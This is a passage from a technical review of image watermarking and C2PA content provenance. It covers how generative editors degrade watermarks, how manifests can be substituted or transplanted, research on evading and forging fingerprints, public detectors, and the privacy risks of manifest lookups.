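The watermark tests so far involve filters, crops and overlays. A generative editor can redraw the whole picture, even when the user asks for a small change. In *Are Watermarked Images Editable?*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) edited watermarked photographs with FLUX.1 Kontext, a model that follows written instructions. They counted TrustMark as detected if at least 63 of its 100 bits were correct, which happens by chance about 1% of the time. It remained detectable in 16.1% of bedroom pictures, 41.7% of church pictures and 60.6% of general photographs. The general photographs had milder edits, such as a change of lighting or an added butterfly.

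Detection is also a much lower bar than recovering a key. A second paper from the same group, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TRACEMARK*, gives a way to estimate the difference. If a watermark has *k* bits and each flips independently with probability *p*, the information left is

*k* × [1 − H(*p*)], where H(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*).

TrustMark's average bit accuracy after the FLUX edits was 57.7% for bedrooms, 66.1% for churches and 75.5% for general photographs. Those averages correspond to about 2, 8 and 20 bits of information, while identifying one manifest among ten million requires about 23. Some pictures will keep enough information to do this, but a typical one won't. A better decoder doesn't seem to help. When the decoder was retrained on as many as 3,200 edited pictures, detection on new ones stayed within five percentage points of the original decoder's.

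The damage depends heavily on the editor, so a good result with one editor is weak evidence about another. DiffusionCLIP, an older model, left TrustMark detectable in 95 to 96% of pictures. In the *TRACEMARK* study, Wu and colleagues assigned payloads to 100 registered users and tried to identify the right user after an edit. With TrustMark, they succeeded 49.5% of the time after edits by InstructPix2Pix but only 0.9% of the time after edits by SDXL-Turbo, no better than picking a user at random, although the two editors changed the pictures by almost the same amount. Another watermark, VINE-R, did better with SDXL-Turbo (92.2%) than with InstructPix2Pix (52.9%), probably because its encoder is built on SDXL-Turbo.

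Some watermarks hold up much better. In *Latent Watermarks under Generative Editing*, Lee and Cho (2026) tested eight that put the signal into the random noise an image generator starts from. Seven were still detectable in at least 98.6% of images after edits by each of five editors. The eighth, Tree-Ring, dropped to between 63% and 80%. These methods mainly suit AI-generated pictures, although some can be added to existing photographs. Lee and Cho measured only detection, so their results don't show how often a manifest key would survive.

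The company that runs the editor could retrain it to preserve watermarks. Wu and colleagues did this with FLUX.1 Kontext, which raised TrustMark's detection rate to between 98.9% and 100%. This protects pictures only when people use an editor whose operator has chosen to retrain it.

Fingerprints are a partial fallback when an edit affects only part of the picture. In the benchmark by Kazempourradi and colleagues, SSCD ranked the original first for 97.9% of 6,000 pictures with local edits, such as an object spliced in or painted out. But when the edit covered a quarter of the picture, only 33% of scores passed the threshold. A service could still show the original as a possible match if it accepted more false matches.

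## Forged bindings, contradictory signals and privacy

A lookup can mislead by accident, because of editing, compression or a resemblance between files, or because somebody has tampered with the link between a file and its manifest. C2PA's Resolution API specification describes two cases of tampering, in which an attacker, Mallory, wants to take credit for Alice's work or give it a false history.

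### Substituted manifests

In the photograph case, Mallory replaces the embedded manifest with a newly signed one but leaves Alice's watermark in the picture. The file passes an ordinary check because Mallory's hash matches the file and the signature is valid. If Bob's software also looks up the watermark, it recovers Alice's manifest, and Bob can see that the two manifests list different signers and histories.

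The comparison reveals a conflict but doesn't settle it. C2PA suggests that Bob might believe the manifest from a repository he trusts. Trusted timestamps would be better evidence, since they show who signed first. But signing first doesn't prove authorship either, because someone could watermark and register an old photograph that its real author never signed. C2PA (2024) includes this risk in its harms assessment.

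The other case involves a sound recording. Mallory strips Alice's manifest, makes her watermark unreadable, and adds a new watermark that leads to a false manifest in a vendor's repository. Bob's software then finds only Mallory's manifest. C2PA responds that Bob will notice that Mallory, not Alice, signed it. But to anyone who doesn't already expect the recording to be Alice's, Mallory will look like the author.

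A fingerprint search could find Alice's manifest here, because it doesn't depend on her watermark. The vendor could also run that search before accepting Mallory's manifest, but each repository's operator decides whether to do this.

The signer's name can also be misleading. C2PA warns in its security considerations that an attacker may obtain a certificate with the same name as a trusted organisation, or a similar name, from a different certificate authority. It recommends showing readers the full certificate chain, but few readers are likely to know which authority a newspaper normally uses.

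### Transplanted watermarks

Mallory could also copy Alice's watermark onto a fake picture, so that a lookup returns Alice's genuine manifest for something she never photographed. The signature protects the manifest's description of Alice's picture, but not the link from the watermark to the manifest.

C2PA defends against forged bindings by storing a fingerprint of the original in the manifest. After a lookup, Bob's software computes the same kind of fingerprint from the picture he has and compares the two. Mallory can't alter the stored fingerprint without invalidating Alice's signature.

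Kazempourradi and colleagues didn't test this check. It compares only two pictures, so it can use a looser threshold than a search through a whole registry. If it accepted one unrelated pair in ten thousand, their fingerprint results suggest that DINOv2-S would pass at least 79% of genuine altered copies, up from 61% at the stricter threshold they used for searches.

The check should therefore catch a watermark carelessly pasted onto an unrelated picture, but it won't catch a small edit to Alice's own picture. When an edit covered 1% of a picture, the copy detector SSCD still counted 99% of the edited versions as matches.

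Finding such an edit requires the original picture. The researchers aligned edited copies with their originals and marked the pixels that differed. The average F1 score was 0.75, where 1 means the software marked every edited pixel and no others. Replaced text was easiest to locate, at 0.93, and objects that AI had painted out were hardest, at 0.56. A repository that keeps only manifests and small thumbnails can't support such a precise comparison.

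### Evading and forging fingerprints

A careful attacker would also try to make the fingerprint match. Kazempourradi and colleagues measured how often this succeeds when attackers have the fingerprint software, using 100 registered pictures for each test. Evasion means that a registered picture no longer matches itself, and forgery means that an unrelated picture becomes the top match for a chosen registered one. The table gives the largest change to any pixel, on a scale of 256 brightness levels.

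| Fingerprint | Altered copies found | Evaded (2 levels) | Forged |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 2021 contest winner | 75.5% | 100% | 100% (8 levels) |
| SSCD | 71.2% | 100% | 97% (8 levels) |
| DINOv2-S | 61.2% | 100% | 36% (8 levels) |
| PDQ | 49.5% | 22% | 6% (16 levels) |
| ISCC, 64-bit | 42.7% | 81% | 4% (16 levels) |

The best copy detectors were the easiest to fool with a forged match. The researchers attribute this to scores that change smoothly as the pixels change. Smooth scores let a detector recognise an altered copy, but they also let an attacker adjust an image step by step towards a match. The simple hashes resisted forgery even when the changes visibly damaged the picture, but they find far fewer genuine copies.

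The attacks were basic, so a skilled attacker would probably do better. However, changes computed on three other models evaded the contest winner for only 10% of pictures and PDQ for none. Not knowing which fingerprint a service uses can therefore hinder an attacker. Combining a learned fingerprint with a hash may also help, since a forger would have to match both with the same picture, but the benchmark does not test this.

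Audio and video fingerprints were no safer. Small changes defeated every audio fingerprint in the study, and every video fingerprint failed against a slight crop, a deliberate attack on its model, or both.

### Detectors that anyone can run

Open lookup works best if any browser can read any watermark, but an attacker with unlimited use of a detector can keep testing altered pictures against it. *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft study (Young, Vaughan et al., 2026), therefore calls for extra safeguards, such as multiple watermarks or unique keys, before a company makes its detector public.

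Digital signatures don't have this problem, because the public key that checks a signature can't create one. In *On the Difficulty of Constructing a Robust and Publicly-Detectable Watermark*, Fairoze, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues (2025) proved that a watermark could work the same way and also survive ordinary processing, if suitable components existed.

In this design, the signer computes an embedding of the picture, which is a kind of fingerprint, and signs it. A robust watermark then carries both the embedding and the signature inside the picture. Anyone can read them, check the signature, compute a new embedding from the picture, and compare it with the signed one. A forger must either fake the signature, which is practically impossible, or find a different picture whose embedding is close enough to the signed one.

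The data is too large for current watermarks. The signature alone takes at least 384 bits at standard security, while TrustMark's developers evaluated their watermark with no more than 200 bits. Fairoze and colleagues suggest keeping the data in a database and embedding only a reference to it, which they say doesn't weaken the scheme. This version closely resembles C2PA's check, in which a watermark leads to a signed manifest containing a fingerprint, so both have the same weak point.

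The embedding is the weak point. The researchers tested how well various models separate copies of a picture from different pictures, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. SSCD scored 0.986 on untouched pairs. After an attack that changed pixels by at most 4 levels, it scored 0.057, which means it nearly always rated different pictures as more alike than copies.

Fairoze and colleagues saw a weak tendency for better models to resist attack better, which seems to contradict the benchmark. The difference depends partly on how model quality is measured. DINOv2 scored highest on untouched pairs in their study, while SSCD found more altered copies in the benchmark. Both studies found DINOv2 harder to manipulate than SSCD, and neither found a model that is safe to rely on against an attacker.

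In early 2025, Fairoze and colleagues wrote that every known industry watermark restricted detection to trusted users. Google has since opened its SynthID portal to everyone, but the detector still runs on Google's servers, where the company can limit repeated queries. TrustMark's decoder is open source, so anyone can run it on their own computer without such limits.

### Valid manifests that leave out AI

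A signer can also mislead without altering either binding. In *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking*, Nemecek, He and colleagues (2026) generated 500 pictures with Stable Diffusion XL and marked them with Pixel Seal, which stood in for a generator's "made by AI" watermark. They then signed each picture in two ways, with one manifest declaring that AI had created it and another recording only an edit in a photo editor and omitting the source field.

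Both manifests were cryptographically valid. The Content Credentials Verify website labelled a picture as AI-generated when it carried the honest manifest, but as human-edited, with no mention of AI, when it carried the other. Its only warning was that it didn't recognise the certificate's issuer, because the researchers had signed their own certificate. According to Nemecek and colleagues, the standard doesn't require signers to disclose that content is AI-generated.

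The researchers proposed a check that reads the manifest and the watermark together, and flags a picture if the watermark identifies it as AI-generated but the manifest doesn't. The check correctly classified all 3,500 test images, including 1,500 that the researchers had compressed, cropped or put through a simulated screenshot before signing. All the test images came from the original 500 pictures.

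The perfect score mostly reflects how well this one watermark survived. The check required 75% of the payload's bits to be correct, and no marked image fell below 90%. The test included no signed camera photographs, so it doesn't show how often the check would wrongly flag one. A weaker watermark might disappear and leave only the misleading manifest.

A watermark that led to the generator's original manifest could expose the omission more precisely. Bob would see a signed statement from the AI company next to a later manifest that doesn't mention AI. The AI company would be in Alice's position from the photograph case. The lookup requires a stored manifest and an exact key, so it would fail for the worst test image, where about 25 of the 256 bits were wrong.

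Recovery can also protect genuine photographs. Young and colleagues describe how someone could make a trivial change to a real picture with an AI tool, whose watermark would then make the whole scene look synthetic. A recovered manifest with a thumbnail of the original and a record of the edited area would show how little had changed.

### Which results deserve confidence

Young and colleagues counted 60 possible combinations of results from checking a file's manifest, watermark and fingerprint. Of these, 20 justify high confidence, and they reduce to two situations. Either the embedded manifest is valid and its hash matches the file, or a watermark leads to a stored manifest whose hash matches the file. They recommend that public tools consider showing only high-confidence results, and clearly separate any weaker ones.

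By this standard, the most common kind of recovery receives low confidence, because a social network's recompression breaks the hash match. The researchers would show such a result only to investigators, whereas Digimarc's extension shows it to any reader.

Showing nothing would discard much of what soft bindings recover, and Young and colleagues acknowledge that journalists and civil society groups may need weaker evidence. They also warn that people may start to distrust pictures without credentials, which would hurt witnesses who couldn't use the technology. It is probably better to show a recovered manifest as a possible source, alongside its thumbnail. C2PA's harms assessment goes further and recommends that a person verify every soft-binding match.

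The Microsoft procedure treats a file as validated and skips the watermark if the embedded manifest is valid and the hash matches. Mallory's replacement manifest would therefore pass if its certificate were trusted, and so would the manifest that omits AI. To catch either one, software would have to look up the watermark even when both checks pass.

High confidence here also means only that the file is the one the signer signed and that the signer's statements are unchanged. Young and colleagues vouch for the accuracy of those statements only when a trusted service both generates and signs the media online. They say conventional offline cameras can't support high-confidence results unless the hardware includes a secure enclave, a protected area for signing keys.

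### Privacy

C2PA's own documents raise most of the privacy objections to soft binding. They mainly describe anticipated harms, and the precedents they cite come from other technologies rather than manifest lookups. C2PA mentions activists identified through data from the dating app Grindr, and WITNESS's *Harms modelling in the C2PA* cites the leak of John McAfee's location through photo metadata. Both cases show that small disclosures can expose people.

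One objection is that recovery can restore details somebody removed on purpose. A photographer might publish a picture with its location and later release a version without the location. If the repository still holds the earlier manifest, the watermark may lead back to it. C2PA's harms assessment gives the example of journalists and human rights defenders in Afghanistan who removed pictures and personal information from the internet.

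To give creators control, C2PA recommends that software add soft bindings only if the creator opts in, and that repositories let creators redact manifests, delete them or block lookups. C2PA also requires random data in each assertion so that nobody can guess a redacted detail from its hash. That doesn't help if a repository returns the unredacted manifest, and deleting one copy of a manifest doesn't remove copies held elsewhere.

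A persistent watermark can also link every repost of a picture to one record, and perhaps to one person. C2PA anticipates that governments might use manifest repositories to track dissidents or demand the records in them. It notes that the standard doesn't require creators to store manifests remotely or open them to public lookup, and that it lets signers remain anonymous or use a pseudonym.

*Privacy for C2PA signers* (Paquin, 2026) explains that pseudonyms provide limited protection. Anyone can see when the same pseudonymous certificate signed two files. Using a new certificate for each file hides the link between them from readers but not from the certificate's issuer. Paquin prototyped two methods that hide the link from both, but the current standard doesn't support one and supports the other only with reservations. None of these methods prevents a repository from recording which account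 uploaded a manifest.

Opting in may not remain voluntary. Kaye and Dixon (2025) warn in *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA*, a review for the World Privacy Forum, that companies' implementations could override C2PA's privacy guidance. WITNESS, a human rights group, raises the possibility of laws that force journalists to identify themselves through the system. C2PA proposes to lobby against such laws, which is a much weaker safeguard than a technical limit.

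Lookups affect viewers' privacy as well as creators'. Looking up a watermark's value can reveal to the repository's operator which picture someone at a particular IP address is viewing. A lookup through `/matches/byContent` sends the picture itself, which may be private. C2PA's security considerations discuss this kind of tracking for remotely stored manifests and icons, and note that viewing some material is a crime in certain countries. The same reasoning applies to soft-binding lookups.

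C2PA suggests asking the viewer before loading anything, or sending requests through a trusted server that hides the viewer's address, although the server's operator can then see the requests. Searching by value reveals less than uploading the file, but it requires a decoder on the viewer's device, which brings back the security problem of public detectors.

A fingerprint also reveals something about the picture. Kazempourradi and colleagues trained software to reconstruct 64-by-64-pixel thumbnails from fingerprints alone, and the results showed recognisable colours, layouts and types of object. When they used reconstructions from DINOv2-S fingerprints as search queries, 1.7% retrieved the correct original from 5,000 pictures, about 85 times the rate for guessing. This privacy risk matters most when a manifest circulates without its picture, for example after the creator has taken the picture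 down.

The proposed remedy is to keep raw fingerprints on the server and publish only a version scrambled with a secret key. The reconstructions identified originals no better than chance without the right key, but 0.8% still succeeded with it. The keyed version also found only 51.9% of altered copies, about nine percentage points fewer than the raw fingerprints.

Secret keys make C2PA's defence against transplanted watermarks harder to use. Bob's software needs the key to compute a keyed fingerprint for comparison, but giving everyone the key would defeat the purpose of keeping it secret. The repository would have to make the comparison instead, so Bob would have to send it the picture.
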